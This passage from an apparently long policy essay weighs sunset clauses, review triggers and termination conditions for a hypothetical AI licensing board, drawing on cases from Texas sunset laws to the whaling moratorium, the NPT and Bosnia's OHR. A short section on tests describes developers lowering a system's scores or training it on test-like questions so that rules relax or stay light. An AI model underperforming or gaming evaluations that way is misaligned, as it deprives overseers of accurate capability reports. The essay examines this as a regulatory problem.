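| Kaufman | Executive-department agencies that existed in 1923, checked in 1973 | 27, about 15% |
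| Lewis | 426 agencies created 1946–1997, inside and outside departments | 251, 59% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same agencies, without those designed to be temporary | 227, 57% |

Much of the gap comes from how the studies chose their agencies. Kaufman's method missed any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. His 1923 agencies had already survived their early years, when closure may be more likely. He also left out independent agencies, which may be less durable than those inside a department.

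The definition of termination also matters. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and original functions, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining functions. Lewis agrees that the government rarely gives up a function it has taken on. The powers that worry critics of an immortal bureaucracy therefore often outlast the agencies that held them.

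Lewis's data provide a rough baseline for Texas. They record 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, so about 3.8 percent of agencies ended each year. At that rate, 37 percent would end within twelve years, the usual gap between Texas reviews. Texas abolished or merged only 16 percent of the agencies and programs it reviewed. The comparison is loose because Lewis studied newer federal agencies and Texas may also close agencies outside the sunset process. Still, it provides no evidence that sunset review ends more agencies than ordinary politics does.

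Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as under divided government. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action, but an election could still put the Board at risk of closure, even if its statute had no expiry date.

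Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data to see how an agency's risk of being closed changes with age. The risk starts low, peaks at around five years and then falls, though unevenly. They argue that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare, visible failures, and wait for several before acting because closing an agency is costly and hard to undo. Politicians therefore have little reason to close an agency that gets through its first decade without a scandal. The risk was also lower when the government ran large deficits, contrary to the usual view that tight budgets lead to closures. Carpenter and Lewis argue that this is because closing an agency costs money at first.

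If this account is right, a first review in about year five would come when legislators have some evidence and are still willing to act on it. A twelve-year cycle would miss that period. But learning from an AI safety board's failures is hard, because the worst one might be a disaster that leaves no opportunity for correction.

Lewis also found that agencies designed to be temporary faced about 3.7 times the risk of closure that other agencies did. The expiry dates may not have caused the closures, because Congress tends to make an agency temporary when its job has a natural end, as with the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold off the assets of failed savings institutions.

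### Effects on spending and rules

In a Common Cause survey, two thirds of respondents in sunset states saw greater efficiency and accountability as main benefits of the laws, according to a copy held by the Alaska Legislature. Legislators had documented savings in at least a sixth of the states. The savings figure is more informative because Common Cause promoted the laws and many respondents presumably helped run them.

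Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, compared spending and employment in states with and without sunset laws. A simple comparison of averages, quoted by Baugus and Bose, showed no statistically significant difference. His fuller analysis found that states with sunset programs spent less and provided more services. He attributed this to legislators watching officials more closely, since the effect was strongest where the legislature reviewed the most agencies and didn't seem to come from closing agencies. This fits the Texas record, but states that chose comprehensive review may also have differed from the others in other ways.

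Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones make a much larger claim. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports their estimate, based on about sixty years of data, that sunset reviews of agencies raised a state's output per person by 27 to 60 percent. I don't find this believable, because closing a few small boards and tightening the management of others could not plausibly make a state a quarter richer. Several early adopters, including Florida, Texas and Georgia, were growing quickly for other reasons. Quandt concedes in his own summary, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, that the average effect is meaningfully smaller when the comparison leaves out badly matched states.

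They also found that the gains came mostly in the first review cycles and tapered off about five years after adoption. This finding deserves more weight because the early burst of closures across the states and the falling returns in Texas are both consistent with it. The gains may have tapered off because legislatures had cleared a backlog of useless bodies and agencies had learned how to pass a review. An AI safety regime would begin without a backlog of old agencies, so it might gain less from the first cycle than the states did.

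Sobel and Dove (2016), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of state regulation more than any other review procedure. This may not reassure supporters of an AI safety regime, because losing a useful rule counts the same in this measure as losing a useless one.

### Federal programs that outlive their authorization

Congress also sets many expiry dates that do not end the program they apply to. It typically passes one law to authorize a program and others to provide the money. The authorizing law often authorizes funding only for certain years. After those years, the agency usually keeps its legal powers, and Congress can continue to appropriate money.

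Congress has continued to fund many programs after their authorizations expired. In 2022, 1,118 authorizations had expired, and programs with expired authorizations received $461 billion, according to Congressional Budget Office figures reported by ExecutiveGov. About 44 percent of the expired authorizations had lapsed more than ten years earlier. In 2024 Congress provided $516 billion under 491 expired authorizations, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure*. That count includes only expired authorizations that still received money, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2022 total. The Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower spending, saw little improvement in 2025.

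The law requires the Congressional Budget Office to report to Congress every year on programs whose authorizations of appropriations have expired or will soon expire. The latest report is *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026). Congress therefore gets regular public warnings that it has missed its own deadlines, but it faces no consequence for ignoring them.

Funding a program past its expiry date isn't always a sign of neglect, because Congress examines many programs when it sets their budgets. It would also be absurd to shut down an essential service because a committee was busy. But these expiry dates don't limit the programs' powers, and the funding period in the Great American AI Act draft wouldn't limit the powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation either.

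### Regulations that expire after ten years

Since 2003, Australian federal law has automatically repealed most "legislative instruments" after about ten years. These instruments are regulations and other rules that ministers and agencies make under powers granted by Parliament. Four states had already introduced similar schemes from the 1980s onward.

Large batches of Australian legislative instruments have expired every six months since April 2015. The government must give Parliament a list of them up to 18 months in advance, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*. Officials prepared the list for 1 April 2026, for example, in August 2024. The responsible department reviews each instrument and decides whether to repeal it, remake it or seek a postponement, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

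The long notice makes an accidental lapse unlikely, and the schedule makes departments reread rules they might have forgotten. But the department that administers a rule also leads the decision about its future, much as American presidents renew their own emergency declarations. If the department wants to keep the rule, it can remake the same text with a new expiry date.

The government can also exempt rules from expiry. The Australian Government's *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* exempts whole classes of instruments as well as particular ones. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 11* describes a 2018 bill that proposed wider exemptions and no time limit on Parliament's power to defer an expiry date. Stephen Argument titled an article *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?* A fair test of the scheme would compare the number of rules that departments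 repealed or substantially rewrote with the number they remade unchanged, postponed or exempted. The total number that reached their expiry date is a poor measure, because many would have been obsolete already.

In Tennessee, administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Quandt and Jones found the clearest gain from expiring rules there, about $3,000 per person, but that figure comes from comparing one state with a statistical estimate of how it would have done without them.

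President Trump tried another version in 2025, ordering agencies to put renewable expiry dates on many energy regulations. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that existing rules would expire after one year and new ones within five. An agency could extend a rule any number of times, by up to five years each time, after inviting public comment on the rule's costs and benefits.

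When officials control renewal, a government that opposes a rule can remove it by doing nothing. Suppose the Board's computing threshold were a ministerial regulation with a five-year life. A minister who opposed licensing could let the threshold expire, and the Board would still exist in law but have nobody to license. The statute could prevent this by keeping the old threshold in force until the minister replaced it or Parliament voted to remove it.

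### What a serious review requires

Baugus and Bose estimate that a review can take several hundred to several thousand hours of work. A small legislative staff that has to examine every agency may only have time to skim each agency's account of itself. The problem would be worse in a review of the Board, because many of the people able to judge its tests would work for the Board or for the developers it licenses. Parliament would probably have to pay for independent experts well before the vote.

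Few people outside special-interest groups are likely to spend much time on sunset reviews, as Baugus and Bose note. A dentist has good reason to attend a hearing about the dental board, while a patient probably won't hear of it. Reviewers who interview members of a profession may therefore learn much more about the burden of its rules than about their benefits. Developers' lawyers would come to every hearing about the Board, but the people a catastrophe might kill would have no particular reason to attend.

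A legislature under pressure from both sides can avoid a real decision by renaming an agency or moving it to another department. This can save money, as it did in Maryland, but it can also let legislators claim to have abolished the agency while firms still fill in the same forms. Reviewers should therefore report which duties and powers would end, not just which agency.

The record suggests that a review has more effect when the agency loses its authority if the legislature does nothing, which is true of Texas agencies but not of federal programs whose authorizations have expired. It also helps if the reviewers don't work for the agency and the legislature can amend the law as well as renew it. But Alaska and Connecticut also reviewed agencies under sunset laws and, in the years Baugus and Bose studied, closed none. We can't tell from the closure figures whether the agencies were all worth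 keeping or the threat of closure was empty. To find out, a legislature could have the reviewers state in advance what evidence would justify ending the Board, and then publish their findings against that standard before the vote.

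## Dates and events that force a review

Texas reviews its agencies on a schedule, whether or not anything has changed. AI can change a lot between scheduled reviews, so the Frontier Licensing Board's statute might also require a review after an accident or when AI systems reach a stated level of ability. Whether the trigger is a date, an event or a measured threshold, the drafters have to decide who detects it, who must respond and by when, and what happens if nobody responds.

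| Trigger | Example for the Board | Who detects it | Who must respond, and by when | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The end of every second year | Anyone | The minister, with a report within 60 days | The Board continues |
| External event | A licensed system causes a serious accident | The developer, the Board or the press | The minister, with a report within 90 days | The Board continues |
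| Measured threshold | An AI system can do a skilled person's week of work | Whoever runs the test | The Board, with new licence rules within six months | The old rules continue |

In every row, the existing regime stays in place if nobody responds. A court might order a late minister to write the report, but it couldn't order Parliament to agree with it. To give the trigger more force, the statute has to change what happens when nobody responds. For example, the computing threshold could lapse if the minister's report is a year late.

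An accident is a visible sign that rules may be too weak, but no comparable event shows that they have become too strict. If a statute relies on accidents to prompt reviews, those reviews will mostly consider tightening the rules, so critics of indefinite control also need reviews triggered by a date or a measurement.

Existing AI frameworks are often vague about what would trigger a review. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* points out that nobody can tell what information would lead the European Union to add a use of AI to its high-risk list or remove one. The article does not treat this as a clear defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every case. But it means that a company that wants a rule relaxed can't show that it has produced the required evidence.

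### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments set catch limits for whales, voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Changing the limits takes three quarters of the votes cast, and the moratorium passed by 25 to 7, with one vote to spare. The new paragraph 10(e), in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule*, set all commercial catch limits at zero, with no end date. It also committed governments to a comprehensive assessment of the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest", after which they would "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits".

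The International Whaling Commission's scientists spent over eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a new formula for setting safe catch limits, according to the commission's *The 'moratorium'*. The formula accounts for large errors in past catch reports and for environmental disasters. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, cites a leading fisheries scientist's view that applying the formula worldwide would close almost every fishery. The formula still allowed some catches from abundant stocks, such as certain minke whales.

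In 1992 the scientists unanimously recommended a draft of the formula. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that 16 of the 28 countries at that year's meeting in Glasgow voted to set up a monitoring scheme within which they would later set quotas. Eleven abstained, and only Norway, which wanted to end the moratorium at once, voted against. Iceland had left the commission that week. The scientists finished their part of the work a year later, but the commission failed to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired their committee, resigned and wrote that the commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science".

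Governments accepted the catch-limit formula in 1994, but the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred its use until they had also agreed on inspection, observers and other controls and written them into the binding rules. Without inspection, whalers could secretly exceed the limits, and governments had just learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

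Morishita counts more than 40 meetings about these controls over more than ten years, and accuses anti-whaling countries of proposing a new condition whenever the other side accepted one. In 2004 the commission's chair proposed a package under which paragraph 10(e) would become invalid on a specific day and countries could hunt commercially only in their own waters for an initial period, perhaps five years. Some governments objected to any link between agreeing on the controls and lifting the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed an amendment to adopt a set of controls and lift the moratorium. It received 23 votes, with 29 against and five abstentions, but needed 39 of the 52 votes cast.

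The moratorium stayed in place because continuing was the default. If it had needed a three-quarters vote to continue past 1990, a 29–23 majority for keeping it would have fallen ten votes short. Some countries might have voted differently under that rule, but the whaling countries would have had the blocking minority.

Simple-majority votes had no legal effect on the moratorium. In 2006 a resolution declaring it "no longer necessary" passed by one vote. In 2018 the commission reaffirmed the moratorium by 40 votes to 27, with four abstentions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin). At the same meeting Japan proposed letting a simple majority change the binding rules. The proposal failed (IISD, 2018), and Japan left the commission the following year.

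The moratorium was still in force after the October 2026 meeting in Hobart. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) describes a draft resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling but was withdrawn on the last day. The three-quarters rule also blocked an anti-whaling proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary, which fell four votes short, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

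The two sides disagree about what governments agreed to in 1982. Morishita, writing from a Japanese fisheries institute, argues that they agreed to a temporary suspension while scientists filled gaps in the data. He quotes the British delegation, which said in 1981 that it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, a British government statement from October 2026, calls the same measure a "global ban". The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) stresses that most member states support the moratorium even though the commission has approved the catch formula.

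Morishita is right that the text describes a suspension with a scientific review. But under the text, governments only had to consider a change, and they could then refuse it. The commission says that differing views on whether whaling was acceptable at all also contributed to the 1982 decision. A government that opposed all whaling had no reason to change its vote because of a population estimate.

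The coalition behind an AI pause might include some members who want proof that developers can control advanced systems and others who would oppose superintelligence even with such proof. Once researchers had satisfied the first group, the second could still keep the pause in place if it had enough votes to block a change. Critics should therefore ask for more than a promise to consider the evidence.

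The deadlock also hurt the moratorium's supporters, because Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt commercially without catch limits agreed by the commission. A compromise proposed in 2010 would have kept paragraph 10(e) but let existing whaling continue for ten years under the commission's control, with substantially lower catches. It failed, partly because campaigners feared that any approved catch would undermine the ban.

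The International Whaling Commission has handled indigenous peoples' hunts differently. Their catch limits used to lapse unless a three-quarters vote renewed them, and Greenland lost its quota that way in 2012. Under the commission's *Amendments To The Schedule*, agreed in 2018, the limits can extend every six years from 2026 without a new vote if certain conditions are met, including scientific advice that the hunt won't harm the stock. The commission could have written a similar rule for commercial whaling, but the anti-whaling countries would have had to give up their veto over a return to it.

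### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's one decision

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also set a date for reconsideration, but it required a decision. In the treaty, five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament in good faith, and the other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed an unlimited duration, but Italy and some other states without nuclear weapons didn't want to bind themselves forever to an untested bargain.

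The compromise, Article X(2), required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect. There, a majority of all parties would choose to extend the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for several fixed periods. They could not vote to end it in 1995. A single fixed period would presumably have ended the treaty when it ran out, since the article provided for no second conference. A series of periods might have worked like repeated renewals, but the article left open whether each new period would need a vote. It also left open what would happen if no option won a majority.

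When the parties met in New York in April 1995, indefinite extension had the most support. Canada's proposal for it had more than 100 sponsors, and 90 of the 178 parties made a majority. Indonesia and ten other states wanted successive 25-year periods. The conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, wanted to avoid a vote that would expose the split, and on 11 May the conference adopted indefinite extension without a vote.

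States that had wanted a shorter term got promises in return. The conference agreed to strengthen its five-yearly reviews and set a goal of completing a nuclear test-ban treaty by 1996. It also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the treaty under review stayed in force.

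The date in Article X(2) gave states without nuclear weapons bargaining power, because they could threaten to withhold renewal if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. They gave up that power at a single conference when they agreed to extend the treaty permanently. Many of them had good reasons to want permanence, since a treaty that might end in 2020 would have encouraged their neighbours to prepare for that year.

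A statute for the Board could prevent this by limiting every renewal to, say, ten years. An ordinary statute can't stop a later parliament from passing a permanent law, but critics would at least get a debate on whether the law should be permanent. The limit would be more secure in a treaty, because removing it would require an amendment.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers have written measured thresholds into their own safety policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under that policy, for example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training more powerful ones.

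This trigger did change the default, since training was supposed to stop until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic applied it cautiously at least once, in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

But Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests, judged the results and controlled the policy. In 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and removed the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

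Anthropic can defend the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful ones. That may be correct, but under the new rule a pause is most likely when the company has the least to lose from it. Because the new condition directly concerns competitors, the change is better evidence that competition erodes safety rules than the European delay or Canada's lapsed bill. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

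A company can follow every version of such a policy and still do what the first version forbade. Requiring companies to publish changes helps a little. California's SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its safety framework and explain why it made the change, but the state can't use that provision to block it. If the Board had to approve any weakening of a threshold, the developer could still argue that the threshold was wrong, but it would have to persuade the Board.

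### A convention called by a threshold

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a trigger tied to the start of what he calls an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI might greatly speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. Experts would define that starting point in advance, using guidelines such as test scores, investment in AI and economic indicators. A panel of leading experts would decide when the world had reached it.

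The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel had decided. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on the problems expected to follow, including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

The panel would need to act before AI systems became too dangerous or any country became far stronger than the rest, but not before politicians could see that the explosion was near. MacAskill thinks a clear starting point would help politicians act on a process that otherwise speeds up gradually. Delegates could also use better AI advice than anyone has now. The pause is short so that the leading country, which he expects to be more than a month ahead, could stop without losing its lead.

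This trigger, unlike a report to Parliament, stops development unless the United States breaks its commitment. But development resumes a month later whether or not the delegates have agreed on anything, although MacAskill suggests they could extend the convention if they needed more time. A country that expected to gain from resumed development could wait for the month to end. Countries with less AI could do little about that, since MacAskill expects the United States to make the final decisions.

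The panel could also call the convention too soon, after a benchmark result that turned out to mean little. Or it could never call it, while governments put off dealing with slower dangers. MacAskill thinks the strongest alternative is to regulate each problem as soon as possible. He prefers a convention partly because delegates would know more by then, and he expects much of the drafting to happen in advance, as it often does for national constitutions.

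However, waiting for better information can mean acting too late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has complete information and may be useless later. If an intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, the delegates might arrive after the important decisions had been made.

### Approval that depends on the facts

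Aviation regulators use triggers that can end an approval. A standard called DO-330 governs when engineers may rely on software tools to build and check aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes three cases. If the tool and its working environment are unchanged, its approval carries over. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse the effects and renew any parts of the approval that the change has undermined.

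A change of any size requires new work if it affects what the tool's results prove about the aircraft. Otherwise, even a large change may leave the approval intact. The applicant has the burden of proof, so an applicant who does nothing after a relevant change loses the approval, whereas under most review clauses the rule stays in force if nobody acts.

The Board could copy this for licences. A developer might test a system as a chatbot and later let it run programs and spend money. The developer would then have to show that the old tests still covered the new use, or lose the licence for it.

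Critics could apply the same principle to the Board's own rules. Suppose the Board justifies its computing threshold by claiming that only very large training runs produce dangerous systems. If researchers then built a dangerous system with a tenth of the computing power, the claim would be false, and the Board would have to justify the threshold again within a year or lose the power to enforce it.

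This second use is riskier. An aircraft can stay on the ground while engineers check a tool, but if the threshold lapsed, developers could start training at once. The discovery in this example also suggests the rule is too weak, and cancelling it would remove what protection there was. The statute could instead require a stricter temporary threshold when the evidence points to more danger, and let the old one lapse only when the evidence points to less danger. Somebody outside the Board would have to judge which way the evidence points.

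### When the test stops working

A measured threshold is useful only if the test can show which systems exceed it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

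Suppose the Board's statute requires a review when a system reaches 40 hours. METR's current tasks could not reliably distinguish a system at 20 hours from one at 80, so nobody could tell whether the review was due. If task lengths doubled every four months, systems would go from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, less time than many legislatures need to pass an amendment.

METR or another tester could write longer tasks, but people would have to do them first to establish how long they take. If three skilled people each attempted fifty 40-hour tasks, they would need 6,000 hours in total, or about a year of full-time work each. The test might be out of date again soon after they finished.

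A test score can also change meaning. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that they would remain too hard for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 soon solved more than a quarter of them. Epoch later added a harder tier, on which the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reported a score of 97.6 percent in September 2026 on a corrected version of that tier, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The correction addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, so a legal threshold of 50 percent would have meant something different after the correction than before.

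The developer may also influence the result. A developer that wants to avoid a stricter rule can lower its system's score by giving the system less time, fewer tools or worse instructions during the test. If a high score on a safety test would relax a rule, the developer has a reason to raise the score, and can train the system on similar questions. The Board could reduce both problems by running the tests itself with full access to the system, if it could hire people as skilled as the developer's own staff.

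The statute also needs a rule for unclear test results. If crossing a threshold would trigger stronger safeguards, the Board can treat an unclear result as a crossing, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, though this will sometimes burden a harmless system. If crossing it would relax a restriction, the same caution means treating an unclear result as a failure, and the restriction could then last for decades because nobody had written a better test. To prevent that, the statute could give the Board a year to adopt a replacement test. If the Board missed the deadline, an independent panel would choose one, and the restriction would stay in force for a fixed period while developers took the new test.

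## Conditions for ending a regime and who certifies them

Unlike a review, a termination condition is meant to end the regime. Suppose the Frontier Licensing Board's statute said that the Board closes "when advanced AI is safe". Nobody could apply that condition without first settling who decides, on what evidence, and whether the Board then closes automatically or only after another vote.

A complete condition has four parts: the fact to be established, the evidence for it, the certifier who judges the evidence, and the legal effect of the certifier's finding. For example, the fact could be that developers can reliably detect dangerous behaviour in their systems. The evidence would be trials in which the certifier's own staff planted such behaviour and developers had to find it. The certifier would be a panel of nine scientists, and the Board would close ninety days after the panel found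 that developers had this ability. If the statute leaves a part out, whoever fills it in later can decide when the regime ends.

Some facts are easy to check, such as whether a territory has become an independent state. Others are contestable, meaning that honest people with the same evidence can disagree about them. Examples are whether a system is "safe" and whether there is "broad scientific consensus", the phrase used in the 2025 superintelligence statement. If 80 percent of researchers think a method works but the other 20 percent include most of those who have tried to break it, nobody can say for certain whether a consensus exists.

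| Regime | Fact | Evidence | Certifier | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN trust territories | Self-government or independence | Trustees' reports, UN visits, petitions, some plebiscites | General Assembly, or Security Council for the American-run Pacific islands | Trusteeship ends |
| High Representative in Bosnia | Five objectives and two conditions | Mainly the office's own reports | Governments supervising the peace settlement | They can close the office |
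| Ban on Iraqi exports | Iraq has disarmed | UN inspections | Security Council, subject to veto | The ban ends |
| US Voting Rights Act exit | Ten years without voting discrimination | The place's voting record | Federal court | That place leaves federal supervision |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Additional safeguards are in place | OpenAI's security tests | OpenAI | Training resumes |

### The trust territories

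After the Second World War, the United Nations put eleven territories under trusteeship. A trustee such as Britain or France governed each one and was supposed to prepare it for "self-government or independence". All eleven had left trusteeship by 1994, when Palau became independent.

It was easy to check whether a territory had become independent, but hard to check whether it was ready to be. In 1954 a UN mission visiting Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, suggested that it could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any timetable. Tanganyika became independent seven years after the visit. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence, which in effect removed readiness from the test.

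The trustees also could not simply certify themselves, because they had to report to the UN, which sent its own missions and heard petitions from the inhabitants. Italian Somaliland's trusteeship agreement set a ten-year deadline, and the territory became independent in July 1960, five months early.

This record makes termination conditions look somewhat more effective than they were. Britain and France were leaving most of their other colonies in the same years, so the trust territories would probably have become independent anyway. The count also leaves out South West Africa, which South Africa refused to place under trusteeship. The General Assembly declared South Africa's mandate there over in 1966, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that its presence was illegal. Nobody could enforce the Assembly's declaration, and South Africa stayed until the territory became independent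 as Namibia in 1990.

A checkable condition may also have little to do with the regime's purpose. Independence did not show that a new state could keep the peace. Somalia's government, for example, collapsed in 1991. An AI safety regime that ended after, say, ten years without a serious accident would be easy to administer, but developers might spend those years building a system that later caused one.

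### Bosnia's five objectives and two conditions

The 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, created the Office of the High Representative (OHR) to oversee the civilian side of the peace. European Western Balkans' *What's the future of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?* (2026) explains that in 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, an international body supervising the settlement, gave the High Representative the "Bonn powers". These powers let one foreign official impose laws and dismiss elected politicians.

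In 2006 the Council planned to close the OHR in June 2007, then postponed the closure by a year. In February 2008 it replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions, known as "5+2". The objectives required Bosnia to settle who owned state property and defense property, carry out an arbitration award on the Brčko district, make its public finances sustainable and entrench the rule of law. One of the conditions was that Bosnia sign an association agreement with the European Union, which it did four months later.

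The remaining condition was that the Council's Steering Board assess Bosnia positively, based on full compliance with Dayton. Bosnia could therefore meet every other requirement and still fail, because this one depended on the certifier's own opinion.

The office was still open in early December 2026. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, had left in June, and the Steering Board could not agree on a successor. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Konaković i Kallas* reported that the United States and Italy backed one candidate and the other European members preferred another. Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep the Bonn powers, while the United States wanted to rely more on Bosnia's own politicians. Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative. After the Steering Board's December meeting, he called for progress on 5+2 and said he would stay until the board's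 members reached consensus, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*.

According to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*, the OHR reported no progress on the 5+2 list in the six months to mid-October. Almost everyone involved says the office should close eventually. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reported in July that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, and the United States wanted it finally closed.

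The politicians who most want the OHR closed are also blocking the conditions for closing it. The assembly of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, has passed declarations demanding closure. But according to Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN* (2026), its authorities don't recognize the Constitutional Court's rulings on state property and won't register the state as owner. They may prefer to wait for a closure that requires no concessions. European Western Balkans quotes an analyst who thinks the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik also hoped that closing the office would annul Schmidt's decisions.

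The failure to complete the list in eighteen years is consistent with two explanations. Supporters of the OHR can say it proves the country still needs the office, and critics can say that politicians won't make hard compromises while a foreign official has the power to make them instead.

An AI safety regime could fail to end in the same way if ending it depended on someone who benefits from delay. Suppose a licensing rule ends when every large developer has adopted a certain safeguard. A developer that profits because the rule keeps newcomers out could refuse to adopt the safeguard and so keep the rule in force for everyone. The statute could instead end the rule once the safeguard is available to these developers, whether or not they all use it.

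The EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia has no such list. Its authorization expires every year unless the UN Security Council renews it. The Council renewed it unanimously on 30 October 2026, at the same meeting where Russia and China questioned whether the OHR should exist. Russia could have ended the authorization by vetoing the renewal.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, with no end date. In April 1991, after the war, it decided that the ban on Iraq's exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles.

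That agreement needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The legal scholar David Caron called this problem the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). Besides blocking new action, a permanent member can keep an earlier action in force after most members want to end it, so one refusal is as powerful here as it was in the earlier repeal calculation.

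The United States had such a veto, and President George H. W. Bush said in 1991 that he opposed lifting the sanctions while Saddam Hussein held power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. These positions gave Iraq less reason to cooperate with inspectors, because full compliance might not end the sanctions.

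The sanctions ended in May 2003, after a US-led invasion had removed Saddam. The following year the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq may therefore have met much of the condition for a decade without anyone certifying it. This was partly because of the veto, but Iraq had also hidden documents and obstructed inspectors, so even a fair certifier would have had good reason to doubt its compliance.

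Caron suggested that the Council could write a different voting rule for termination into the original resolution, such as letting any ten members end the sanctions, with no veto. The Council has more often used time limits, particularly since 2000. The arms embargo it imposed on Ethiopia and Eritrea that year lapsed after twelve months, by which time the two countries had signed a peace agreement.

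A time limit lets a member with a veto end a regime by blocking its renewal. In August 2023, 13 of the 15 UN Security Council members voted to renew sanctions against people who obstructed Mali's peace agreement, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended. MIRI's draft AI treaty lets the United States and China each prevent an ending, and adding an expiry date would let either of them force one. Under Caron's approach, no single government could do either. The treaty could let, say, eight of ten members of its own Council certify that the danger had passed. But the leading AI powers might refuse to join a treaty that others could end over their objection, and the treaty would protect very little without them.

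### One place at a time

The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 shows how a regime can release those it restricts one at a time. Its Section 5 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. A formula selected places that had used literacy tests or similar devices in 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted in that year's presidential election. Section 5 was temporary, and Congress renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006.

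Under rules in force from 1984, a county could leave federal oversight of its voting changes by proving to a federal court in Washington that its record had been clean for ten years. For example, a court judgment against it for voting discrimination or a federal objection to one of its voting changes would disqualify it. The county had to gather the evidence, and the judges had no stake in the outcome. For ten years after releasing a county, the court could reopen the case if the county did something that would have disqualified it, so a mistaken release could be reversed.

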